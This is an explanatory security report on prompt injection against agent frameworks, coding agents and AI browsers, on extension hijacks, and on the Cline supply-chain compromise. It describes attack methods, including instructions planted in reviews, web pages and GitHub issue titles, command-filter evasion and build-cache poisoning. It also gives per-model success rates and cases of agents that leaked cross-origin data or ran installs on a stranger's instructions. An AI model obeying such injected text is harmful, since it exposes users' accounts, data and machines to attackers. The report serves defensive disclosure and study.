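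The notices also give slightly different CVSS severity scores, 10 in the CVE record and 9.9 from Microsoft, although both list the same component ratings, which produce a score of 9.9. A score of 10 would be correct if the attacker needed no account. The advisory is inconsistent about this, because it rates the flaw as requiring low privileges but also says an attacker could succeed "without needing to sign in".

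Developers had to install this fix themselves, unlike the Copilot repairs. Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited and exploitation as unlikely, but any earlier attack would have left traces on the machines of whoever ran the agent. The May post therefore advises developers to check the whole period in which they ran a vulnerable version for signs of an attack, such as the agent's process starting unexpected programs.

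### A file function exposed by accident

CVE-2026-25592 affected the .NET edition of Semantic Kernel before version 1.71.0 and didn't depend on an evaluator. A plugin lets the agent run Python code in a sandbox, which is supposed to isolate the code from the host, the machine running the agent. Helper functions on the host copy files into and out of the sandbox. Someone had accidentally let the model call the download helper, which saved files wherever its caller asked. An injected prompt could make the agent create a program in the sandbox and save it to a host folder from which Windows would run it at the next sign-in.

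Microsoft removed the mark, so the model can no longer see or call the helper. According to the May post, this change alone breaks the attack chain. Microsoft also added a destination check for developers who call the helper from their own code. The upload helper in both editions had a related weakness in the other direction. It accepted any path on the host, so an injected prompt could copy private files into the sandbox. Developers have to switch on the protection added for uploads.

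The two flaws needed different repairs. In CVE-2026-26030, the Python flaw, the model was supposed to call the search function, but the framework mishandled the value the model supplied. In CVE-2026-25592, the .NET flaw, the model should never have had access to the function. The official classifications obscure this difference. MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) classifies the .NET flaw as path traversal, a failure to confine a program to permitted folders. Microsoft's advisory classifies the Python flaw as "exposed dangerous method or function", which would have suited the .NET flaw better.

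### MS-Agent and CrewAI

Microsoft found the flaws in its own Semantic Kernel, so it had a fix ready when they became public. Outside researchers found the flaws in two other frameworks and reported them through CERT/CC, but those disclosures went less smoothly.

MS-Agent, which comes from ModelScope and is unrelated to Microsoft, has a tool that runs operating system commands through a shell. A denylist of text patterns was supposed to block dangerous commands. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) explains that an attacker could write a harmful command that matched none of the patterns. The agent might pick up such a command while summarising a document or analysing someone else's code.

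CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and had received no statement or patch when it published on 2 March, 46 days later. The flaw became CVE-2026-2256. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, still listed no fixed version. Its severity ratings produce a score of only 6.5 because they count the possible damage to confidentiality and integrity as low and to availability as none. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with the entry's description of the flaw as letting an attacker run arbitrary commands.

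CrewAI, a framework for teams of cooperating agents, had four flaws. Its code interpreter was meant to run Python inside Docker, which isolates programs. If Docker was unavailable, the interpreter fell back to a weaker sandbox that code could escape (CVE-2026-2275). CrewAI also did not make sure that Docker was still running, which led to the same fallback (CVE-2026-2287). The other two flaws needed no code execution. One tool read any file on the server without checking the path (CVE-2026-2285), and the search tools would fetch addresses inside the company's network, a flaw known as server-side request forgery (CVE-2026-2286).

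CERT/CC published *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* on 30 March, 84 days after contacting CrewAI. The first version included the company's response to the two Docker flaws but not to the others. CrewAI pointed out that its documentation described the fallback and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. It conceded that they might not expect the fallback to happen silently. It planned to extend its blocklist and was considering a setting that would stop the interpreter instead of falling back.

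| Disclosure | Where injected text took effect | Vendor's answer at publication | Fix at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-26030 | Python evaluator | Microsoft was also the finder | Yes |
| CVE-2026-25592 | File written to the host | Microsoft was also the finder | Yes |
| MS-Agent | Operating-system shell | None | No |
| CrewAI | Code interpreter, file reader, web requests | Statement on two of four flaws | No complete patch |

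By 20 May, CrewAI had gone further than it first planned. In CERT/CC's revised note, *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), the company acknowledges all four flaws and says current releases fix them. It had removed the code interpreter, told developers to use an external sandbox, and added shared checks on file paths and web addresses to more than twenty tools. The body of the note still has the March wording that no complete patch exists, which misleads readers who stop before the vendor's statement.

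The new address check was also flawed. OSV's *CVE-2026-62240* (2026), published in July, records that before version 1.15.1 an attacker could bypass it with an address that redirected to an internal one. The framework had not checked the redirect's destination.

### Classic web flaws behind a model

Some other software, like the frameworks, treats a model's output as safe. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (August 2026), Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian trace eight familiar web flaws through applications built on language models. They argue that the model usually gives an attacker a way to reach an existing flaw rather than creating a new one.

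Five of the eight have documented examples. The SQL injection example comes from work by Pedro and colleagues, in which a chatbot's database account could read every table and run any type of statement. An outsider could ask in plain language for the whole table of users, and the model would write the query. The cross-site scripting example is the DeepSeek attack. In two other examples, the model's output reaches a page-template engine or a flawed command-running tool.

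The fifth involved a shop's chatbot that looked up orders by number. It never checked whether the person asking had placed the order, and order numbers followed a predictable pattern, so a customer could obtain strangers' addresses. The chatbot needed a permission check. Escaping special characters or validating the format would not have helped, because the model's request was well formed.

The remaining three are scenarios constructed by analogy, and the paper tests only one of them, server-side request forgery. The test used a concert-ticket assistant with a single tool that fetched any web address the model supplied. An administrative service on the same machine accepted requests only from that machine, so the assistant could reach it but outsiders couldn't. Four direct attacks through the chat tried to check whether a network port was open, read user records, delete data, and make a "blind"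 request that changed data but returned nothing. A fifth, indirect attack planted instructions in a concert review that the assistant later read for an innocent user.

Each figure in the table is the number of successful trials out of ten. The direct attacks ran against an assistant with no restrictions. For the planted review, the assistant's prompt also listed the permitted addresses and included an instruction to refuse others.

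| Model | Port test | Data leak | Deletion | Blind request | Planted review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was equally vulnerable in every row, so the choice of model clearly affected how often the attacks worked. The exact rates are less reliable because all ten trials of a scenario took place in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. Claude's refusals became shorter as the trials went on, which suggests that it was partly continuing a pattern. Ten such refusals are weaker evidence than ten in separate conversations. The prompts also weren't adapted to the models that refused,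 so the zeros show resistance to these particular prompts but don't establish resistance to an adaptive attacker.

Adding the rules to the prompt stopped all four direct attacks on every model, but results against the planted review were mixed. Successful attacks fell from five to none on GPT-oss and rose from six to ten on Llama. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the hardening "amplified" the attack on Llama. Their experiment can't establish this, because they also rewrote the review for the hardened version, adding a false claim that the list of permitted addresses had changed. The result does support their broader conclusion that rules in a prompt aren't a security boundary.

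They recommend that the application build the web address itself, so that the model supplies only an event's identifier. For databases, they recommend using read-only accounts and checking each query's structure.

### Command filters in coding agents

Coding agents constantly need to search files and inspect a project's history, and users would soon tire of approving every command, so vendors let some commands run without approval. In October 2025, *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, described the firm's attacks on three popular agents. The firm did not name the agents because disclosure was still under way.

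The weakness was argument injection, in which an attacker controls the options and values that follow a command's name. Some ordinary tools have options that write a file or start another program. An agent that approves a command by its name, without fully checking its arguments, can therefore run the attacker's code through a tool on its safe list. One of the three agents used a more careful design, with a separate handler that built each command from a value the model supplied. This design still failed because the tool interpreted the value as an option.

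*GuardFall*, a survey by the security vendor Adversa AI published on 30 June 2026, covered filters that try to recognise dangerous commands. It examined eleven open-source agents and found that ten could run a harmful command on the user's machine in at least one documented configuration. The central weakness is that the filter reads the command as the agent wrote it, but the shell rewrites parts of the command before running it.

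The ten agents failed in different ways. Three compared the raw text with a list of dangerous patterns. Two first split the command into parts as the shell would, which stopped more attacks but not all. Three had no automatic filter and relied on user approval, which the user could turn off. The last two ran commands in a sandbox by default, which contained the attacks unless someone chose the unsandboxed local mode. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reduced these weaknesses to a single flaw in ten products.

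The attack also worked only if the model issued the command and the agent ran it without asking for approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model tested, refused blunt requests but sometimes complied when the same command looked like a routine part of a project. Adversa AI says unattended systems commonly run commands without approval, but gives no usage figures.

The exception was Continue, which interprets a command much as the shell would before deciding whether to allow it. In its default mode, it either blocked each of the 24 test attacks or asked the user to confirm it. In the command-line version's automatic mode, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, because that mode ignores the filter's requests for confirmation. SC Media reported that Continue blocked every tested bypass, but didn't mention this. The filter also asks for confirmation of many harmless commands, and one reason people turn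 on automatic mode is that answering these requests is tedious.

Longer denylists are unlikely to solve the problem. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 denylists that people had written for agents and published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% failed to fully block the operations they were meant to, and completing one would take about 217 more commands on average. Some of the missing commands were obscure ones that the lists' writers had overlooked. Others were versatile commands that they had deliberately left off because blocking them would break the agent's legitimate work. The tests covered only file operations, so they don't show how well the lists control network access.

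### The model that obeyed or the framework that trusted it

In its May post, Microsoft blames the framework. It argues that the model worked as intended by turning language into function calls, and that developers must treat any value a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. But a model that follows a stranger's instructions against its user's wishes is hardly working as intended, and vendors train models not to do so. The ticket experiment also shows that using a different model can make an attack fail without any change to the application.

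If the model is at fault, the fix is more training or a better prompt, and both only make a successful attack less likely. The developer would also need to repeat the tests whenever the model changed, and no version number would mark an application as fixed. Microsoft's change to the filter protects an agent whichever model it uses, and developers get it by upgrading one package.

A useful test is to imagine a hostile person in the model's place. David C similarly advises considering what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. If someone allowed to search for hotels can run code on the server by typing an odd city name, the search function is broken. Microsoft's March advisory describes this case, with a person submitting the filter and no model involved. The .NET flaw and CrewAI's unchecked file reader also fail the test. All of these flaws should be fixed in the framework,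 even if a better model would have refused to take part in the attack.

The test is less helpful for MS-Agent. A shell by its nature lets a hostile person do harm, and no fix to how the tool handles values will change that. The developers can restrict the commands or the environment they run in. Otherwise they depend on the model's judgement, which better training can improve but not guarantee.

Parameter separation, the principle behind parameterised queries, is the most reliable repair where it applies. Trail of Bits recommends it for command-line tools that accept a marker showing where the options end. It doesn't help when the model writes an entire SQL query or command. It also doesn't check whether the user is entitled to the value supplied, as the shop's chatbot showed.

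Allowlists suit small, well-defined languages. The new Semantic Kernel check is a good example because a search filter needs only a few kinds of expression. A list of approved shell commands is much weaker because each command has its own options. Trail of Bits calls such lists "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox and says developers who must use them should keep them very short.

A sandbox limits what a command can damage and doesn't require anyone to recognise a bad command in advance. Trail of Bits ranks it first for this reason, while Adversa AI considers it sound only when everything inside is disposable. The disagreement is mostly about what people put in the sandbox. A sandboxed agent with access to a real project and real passwords can still destroy the project or leak the passwords. The isolation must also stay on and have no gaps. In two flaws disclosed in 2026, CrewAI's interpreter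 silently switched to a weaker sandbox when Docker was missing, and Semantic Kernel's download helper let the model write files outside the sandbox.

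## AI browsers and the same-origin policy

An AI browser is a web browser with an agent built in or added as an extension. If asked to plan a holiday, the agent might open tabs to compare routes and restaurants, make a reservation and add it to the user's calendar. It works in a browser where the user is already signed in to email, a bank and other accounts. Ordinary browsers protect those accounts from hostile websites largely through the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. The policy applies to scripts in web pages, so it doesn't restrict the agent.

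### Two open tabs

Suppose someone has a bank's website open in one tab and a hostile website in another. Both pages contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs. The same-origin policy stops the hostile site's scripts from reading or changing the bank's page, and from reading the cookies that keep the user signed in. The policy also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many sites do with advertisements.

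An origin consists of a scheme (such as http or https), a host name and a port number. When a script on one page tries to read data from another page, the browser compares the pages' origins and blocks the read unless all three parts match. The http and https versions of the same page therefore have different origins.

The same-origin policy doesn't stop a user from reading an account number in one tab and typing it into another. It also doesn't stop an agent from reading the bank's page, keeping the text in its history and later typing it into a page from a different origin. The browser allows this because no script has read data across origins. If the second page contains an injected instruction to supply the account number, only the agent's resistance to prompt injection keeps the page from getting data that its own scripts could not read.

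### What seven browsers allowed

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven AI browsers handle this boundary. The University of Washington researchers built small test websites on separate origins and questioned each agent by hand in late January and early February 2026. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser with and without Agent Mode, which lets it operate web pages.

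| Browser | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks | Reads masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | If logged in |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
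| ChatGPT Atlas, no Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four rows list the products that the researchers found could be used to bypass the same-origin policy. Each could read a frame from another origin and also type into a page, which provides a way to send out stolen text. Copilot read other tabs more freely than any of them, but it couldn't act on a page.

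The researchers carried out the theft in both directions in Atlas's Agent Mode. In one version, a hostile page took text from a page framed inside it. In the other, a hostile page inside a frame took text from the page around it, as an advertisement on a webmail site might take text from an email. The second version is more realistic, because many sensitive sites block other sites from framing them or treat the user as logged out when framed.

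The evidence against Claude, Gemini and Comet is weaker. To test whether agents would obey a page at all, the researchers told each one to follow the page's instructions, which makes an attack easier than it would be with a real injection. Atlas complied, but the other three refused. The study therefore shows that these three had the access an attack would need, but not that an attack would succeed. The refusals are also weak evidence that the three would resist a determined attacker, since the researchers didn't try to write sophisticated injections.

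The reason an agent doesn't leak also matters. Firefox gives its agent only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicks a button, so the agent can't reveal what is inside a frame. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included framed text in early tests but not in later ones, which suggests that the model's training stopped it from doing so. The tests couldn't always distinguish an agent that was unable to do something from one that declined.

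Unlike the others, Claude for Chrome would run new scripts in any page or frame, including one from another origin. The researchers used this to forge an action on another site, though they gave the command themselves rather than through prompt injection. On the project's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against using Claude for Chrome.

Another weakness, which requires no prompt injection, is that Atlas, Gemini and Comet drew on past chats when answering questions, mixing material from different origins. If a user had once asked about a fake bank site, the agent might later give the fake site's telephone number as the real bank's. The researchers confirmed the mixing but didn't test this attack.

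The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft replied constructively. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection, although the paper calls the Atlas attack a full proof of concept. The paper lists Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity as not having replied. In a later account, the University of Washington says that Perplexity also declined the report, without giving its reason, and that Anthropic and Firefox never responded. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research, and Microsoft's browser was among the safer ones. But the prompts and test sites are public, so others can repeat the tests.

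### Trust zones

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* set out what an attacker gains from different movements of data. The firm divides an AI browser into four trust zones: the chat and its history, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the wider internet. It then names four harmful flows between them:

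- **Injection** brings a stranger's text into the chat.
- **Context in** brings private data from the user's websites into the chat.
- **Reverse context in** uses the chat to change something on those websites or in the browser, such as which account is signed in.
- **Context out** puts data from the chat into a request to the outside.

Combining the flows increases the harm. With injection alone, Trail of Bits got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Adding context out let the agent leak the chat, and adding context in let it also fetch and send out personal data from a site where the user was signed in. Another attack used injection and reverse context in to silently sign the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information.

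The firm compares these attacks to cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. The attacks are especially similar to request forgery because the browser attaches the user's cookies to whatever the agent requests, as it once did to requests that hostile pages triggered.

Trail of Bits also warns that many AI browsers are built on versions of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker could follow a prompt injection with a conventional exploit for an old browser flaw and take over the whole browser, though the firm didn't demonstrate this.

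### How often agents carried data across

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often an attacker can make an agent transfer private details from one site to another. In each test, a simulated user visits two sites. On the first, such as an airline or a pharmacy, the agent does a task that involves private details. On the second, the user asks for something ordinary, such as a reply to a post, but the attacker has placed text on the page instructing the agent to write those details there.

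The tests pair each of ten kinds of private site with each of five destinations (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), giving 50 combinations. Most of the pages are synthetic. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted, so partial leaks don't count.

The paper's results for Atlas total 99 violations in 150 runs, or 66%. Comet's rate was between 61% and 67%, depending on which of three models it used. Atlas leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs when the destination was Google Forms, but in 12 of 30 when it was GitHub. People normally enter personal details in forms, so the injected request may have looked less suspicious there.

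Atlas and Comet had to be operated manually, so Wang and colleagues tested them only with handwritten attacks, running each pairing three times. They could test open-source browsers, such as BrowserOS, more thoroughly with an automated attacker that revised its text after each failure. On BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, handwritten attacks that targeted Reddit succeeded in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the private site, while the automated attacker succeeded in 31% to 73%. The results for Atlas and Comet may therefore understate what a persistent attacker could do. They also aren't comparable with the attack success rates vendors publish for their browser agents, which come from other tasks and attackers.

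The paper also reports a 100% violation rate in some tests without an attacker. In those tests, one site appeared in a frame inside another, and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box. An agent that followed this request would almost inevitably copy text across origins. The researchers saw no violations when BrowserOS visited two separate pages with no injected text, so the 100% rate applies to one risky page layout and is weak evidence about everyday browsing.

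### Commands from a browser extension

All these attacks depend on an agent mistaking text in a page for an instruction. An attacker can also use an ordinary software flaw to take control of the channel that carries the user's real instructions, which doesn't require the agent to make that mistake.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes BragJack, a group of attacks by Gal Weizman of the security company Forever Security. In each of the five products he attacked, the part of the assistant inside the browser takes commands from one of the vendor's web pages, which it trusts. But extensions can alter web pages, as ad blockers do. With two common permissions, Weizman's extension could change the trusted page and issue commands through it, so an extension allowed to change web pages could also control the browser.

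| Product | What the extension gained | CVE and severity | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | CVE-2026-0628, 8.8 | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | None | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Control of the agent | CVE-2026-55945, 4.2 | $5,000 |
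| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | None | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | None | $600 |

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, and Weizman described it publicly in March. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July. Forever Security's own account is the only source for the other three findings. The Edge result suggests that either Copilot gained the ability to act after the University of Washington tests or those tests missed it.

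An attacker would first have to get the extension into the victim's browser, and no one has reported a real attack. A malicious extension can already read pages and act in the user's accounts. BragJack added access to things that extensions can't normally reach, such as local files and the camera.

Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a second finding, a flaw in Claude Dispatch. This feature lets users send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. Dispatch also accepted instructions from any signed-in session on the Claude website, so an extension that could run scripts on that site could send instructions as the user. In the test, Claude installed a package that opened the calculator.

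Two safeguards failed because the extension could impersonate the user. Claude at first hesitated over the unfamiliar package but went ahead after a reassuring message that seemed to come from the user. Claude also asked for approval before acting, but the request appeared in the web page the extension controlled, so the extension could approve it. An approval window in the desktop app would have been outside the web page's control.

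The attack worked only if the victim had Dispatch turned on and was signed in to both the website and the desktop app. Weizman says the attack could also reach a second computer on the same Claude account, such as a work laptop, but the test used only one machine. He says two other Claude features have the same weakness but doesn't show a test.

The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) gives Forever Security's account of Anthropic's response. Anthropic received the report on 14 May and accepted it as valid five days later, but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. On 13 October it told the researchers that it planned to retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. Weizman said the flaw was still exploitable when he published, 174 days after his report. The help page, which Anthropic had updated a few days earlier,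 said that Dispatch was closed to new users and that some existing users could keep it for now, but didn't mention retirement.

The news site CyberScoop reports a related flaw in Claude's Chrome extension. The security firm LayerX found that any other extension could pass it hidden instructions without special permissions, whereas BragJack requires two permissions.

### Reports that vendors declined

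All five vendors paid for the BragJack findings. Researchers who reported that agents obey hostile pages had less success.

Trail of Bits says the vendors whose browsers it attacked declined coordinated disclosure. It doesn't name the vendors or give their reasons, but it says the flaws affect AI browsers broadly. Its post includes the text of several attacks, so attackers have working examples. Users can't tell whether their browser was tested or whether its vendor has fixed anything.

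In August 2026, the security company Zenity presented a set of attacks called PleaseFix at the Black Hat conference. *Los navegadores con IA no son más seguros que Internet Explorer* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the attacks worked on browser agents from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity. In one demonstration, Atlas followed a link under a popular social media post and then messaged all the user's WhatsApp contacts. Zenity said OpenAI had more controls than its competitors, but the attacks still got past them. *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026) explains that asking an assistant to sort the day's email could be enough to start an attack. As with EchoLeak, "zero-click" here means that the user clicks nothing suspicious but does give the agent a task.

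Callahan (2026), in *PleaseFix*, reports that some vendors promised mitigations while others declined to patch, saying the behaviour was intended. The article doesn't identify the vendors in either group. It is also weak evidence, because the site labels its author a "mind", apparently meaning an AI writer.

That answer would have some logic, because the vendor may never have promised that its agent would keep websites apart. Some vendors' reporting policies exclude such findings altogether. But browser makers do promise to keep origins apart, and a user who installs a browser with an agent has little reason to expect an exception. The vendor also intended only for the agent to have this access, and the user never intended a stranger to direct it.

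### Letting data cross on purpose

A stronger defence of the vendors is that a useful browser agent has to cross origins. An agent planning a holiday, for example, must copy dates from an airline's site into a calendar. In the University of Washington study, Firefox's agent was the safest and also the most limited, and the university acknowledges that no clear fix preserves what these browsers can do.

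This is a good argument against a flat ban, but the original policy didn't impose one on users. It stopped transfers by scripts and left people free to copy what they liked. An equivalent policy for agents would allow transfers the user wants and stop those a page has prompted. One way to attempt this is information-flow control, in which the software records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before the data goes anywhere else, as CaMeL does for its structured plans.

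Trail of Bits proposes a simple version that tracks the whole chat. An agent that hasn't read any page or file may send requests anywhere. Once it has read material from one origin, it may contact only that origin. After it reads from a second origin, it may make no requests. Ordinary code can enforce this without relying on the model's judgement. But the holiday planner couldn't open a calendar on another site after reading the airline's site.

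SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS, labels each piece of data the agent reads with the origin it came from. Anything the agent derives from that data inherits the label, so a summary of pages from two origins would carry both labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any differ, it pauses and asks the user to approve the transfer.

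SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to zero. BrowserOS completed about as many tasks as before but took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. The guard also adds to the cost of running the model, though the paper doesn't quantify the increase.

SOPGuard relies on the model for the difficult task of deciding which earlier material a new piece of text came from, and an injection might mislead the model about this too. Wang and colleagues tried such attacks on 100 test cases. Handwritten attacks barely raised the violation rate, and automated ones raised it slightly after many more attempts. The zero violation rate therefore applies to attacks that weren't designed to fool the guard. Labelling everything with every origin in the history would remove the guesswork but cause constant false alarms.

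Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people don't reliably notice warnings and grow tired of repeated permission requests, which weakens the approval step. SOPGuard's evaluation measured the software, not how people respond to its pop-ups. The check also runs when the agent types into a page, whereas Trail of Bits leaked data through the addresses of web requests, so a full defence would have to cover both.

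Google instead limits Chrome's agent to origins related to the user's task. This would let the holiday planner use the airline's site and the calendar but not an unrelated bank's site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome determines which origins are related, or whether a hostile page could influence the result.

Even perfect tracking of origins would miss attacks within one site. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a direct message that caused the agent, when asked for a summary, to collect the names of the user's contacts. The message and the contacts had the same origin. The firm's proposed rule would stop the agent from sending those names to an outside server, but not to the attacker in an Instagram message.

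## The Cline supply-chain attack of February 2026

In February 2026, an intruder published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, probably after gaining access through prompt injection. This was a supply-chain attack, in which someone reaches a product's users by tampering with the software they install. The attacks on Copilot, Semantic Kernel and AI browsers, by contrast, were researchers' demonstrations.

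### From a bug report to the release credentials

Cline's developers host its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a public bug report or request. On 21 December 2025, they added an agent running Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues and draft first replies. The agent ran as a workflow, an automated job on a temporary machine.

The workflow pasted each issue's title into the prompt for Claude, which could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* (2026) that an instruction in the title could make Claude install a package containing an attacker's code. The code ran during installation, before Claude could inspect it. The attack worked every time Khan tried it on a copy of the project, but he doesn't say how many times he tried.

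This alone would have gained an attacker little. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the workflow could read the project's code but not change it. The only secret it could access directly was the key used to pay for Claude. The credentials for publishing releases belonged to a different workflow, which issued a test version every night.

But the two workflows shared a build cache, which stores downloaded components so that later jobs needn't fetch them again. An attacker running code in the sorting job could force out the genuine components and put tampered ones in their place. The nightly job would then load the tampered components and run them with access to the publishing credentials. This attack, called build-cache poisoning, had become much faster in November 2025, when GitHub began discarding old entries from an overfull cache immediately instead of once a day.

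Willison attributes the overlap to both workflows storing components under the same name. But different names probably wouldn't have helped. Khan explains that any workflow on a project's main branch, even one that doesn't normally use caching, can write to that branch's cache under any name.

The job that published production releases didn't use the cache, and Cline required a maintainer to approve those releases. However, the nightly credentials also worked for production releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie credentials to a publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, Cline used one package for both nightly and production releases. Anyone with the credentials could therefore publish a production release directly, without approval.

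GitHub's permissions therefore limited what the agent could do to the code, but not what it could leave in the cache for a job with more permissions. Khan recommended three changes. Removing the agent's shell access would have stopped this injection from running code. Keeping caches out of release jobs would also protect those jobs from any other compromised workflow, with or without an AI agent. If nightly versions had been published under a separate identity, someone who stole the nightly credentials could have published only nightly versions.

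Cline later compared its setup to giving every GitHub user a shell. Imagining a hostile person in the model's place leads to the same comparison. Other agents that read public comments on code have had similar weaknesses.

### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and emailed Cline's security address the same day. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January and messaged the chief executive on 18 January. He sent a final email on 7 February and received only a ticket number. He published on 9 February, 39 days after his first report. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days. His timeline doesn't mention asking a coordinator for help.

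Cline doesn't dispute this history. It told Khan that its response time was "unacceptable" and has since promised to monitor both reporting channels, but it hasn't explained why nobody acted on the reports.

Cline removed the workflow and began replacing its credentials within 30 minutes of publication, so the delay clearly wasn't because the repair was difficult. It also stopped using the cache in its release jobs.

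### The token that stayed active

Removing the workflow prevented further attacks through it, but an intruder who had already copied a publishing token could keep using it until the registry cancelled it. A complete fix therefore also required cancelling every token that the nightly job could have exposed.

Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but the page didn't display the exposed one.

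On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. He passed the warning on, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all the credentials and that an audit of every release since 21 December had found no unauthorised ones. The audit couldn't show whether anyone had stolen a token, because a stolen token that hadn't been used yet would have left no trace in the releases.

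At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, about eight hours after its release, according to the official advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). The program itself was unchanged in 2.3.0, but installing that version also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

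*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a post for the security firm StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads. That count can include repeat and automated downloads, so the number of affected machines is unknown. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

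The advisory rates the incident as low severity, and Cline says the release delivered no malicious code, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the same release as malicious. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent because it can run commands, read a user's files and keep working in the background. He also cites a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the release installed the latest version, which should have had the fix.

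The "low" rating fits what the intruder chose to install, but the token would have let the intruder put any program on those machines. The advisory covers only the unauthorised release. It lists no CVE or CWE identifier and doesn't mention prompt injection, so a search for such flaws would miss it. Cline issued it months before an EU law began requiring manufacturers to report exploited flaws.

Cline now publishes to npm only through GitHub jobs that prove their identity for each release, which leaves no long-lived token to steal. According to Likhith, earlier releases had already used this method. StepSecurity flagged version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes, partly because someone had published it by hand. The safer method hadn't protected Cline because the old token still worked. When Cline replaces a credential, it now also tests that the old one fails.

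### What is known about the intruder

Cline has confirmed that the intruder used the exposed npm token, but according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the intruder got it.

The best evidence comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury searched an archive of public GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue that an unknown account had opened in Cline's project on 28 January, with a prompt injection in the title. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title. The injection's wording closely resembled tests that Khan had run on 2 January in a copy of Cline's project, and Khan confirmed to Bargury that this copy had been public.

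Khan had separately noticed unusual failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool he had written and published.

Someone therefore tried the injection before Khan published, and someone very probably tampered with the cache. The available evidence doesn't show that Claude followed the instructions in that particular issue and that the tampered cache then exposed the token. Khan said the intruder's first step was unclear, although he thought the issue workflow was the most obvious route.

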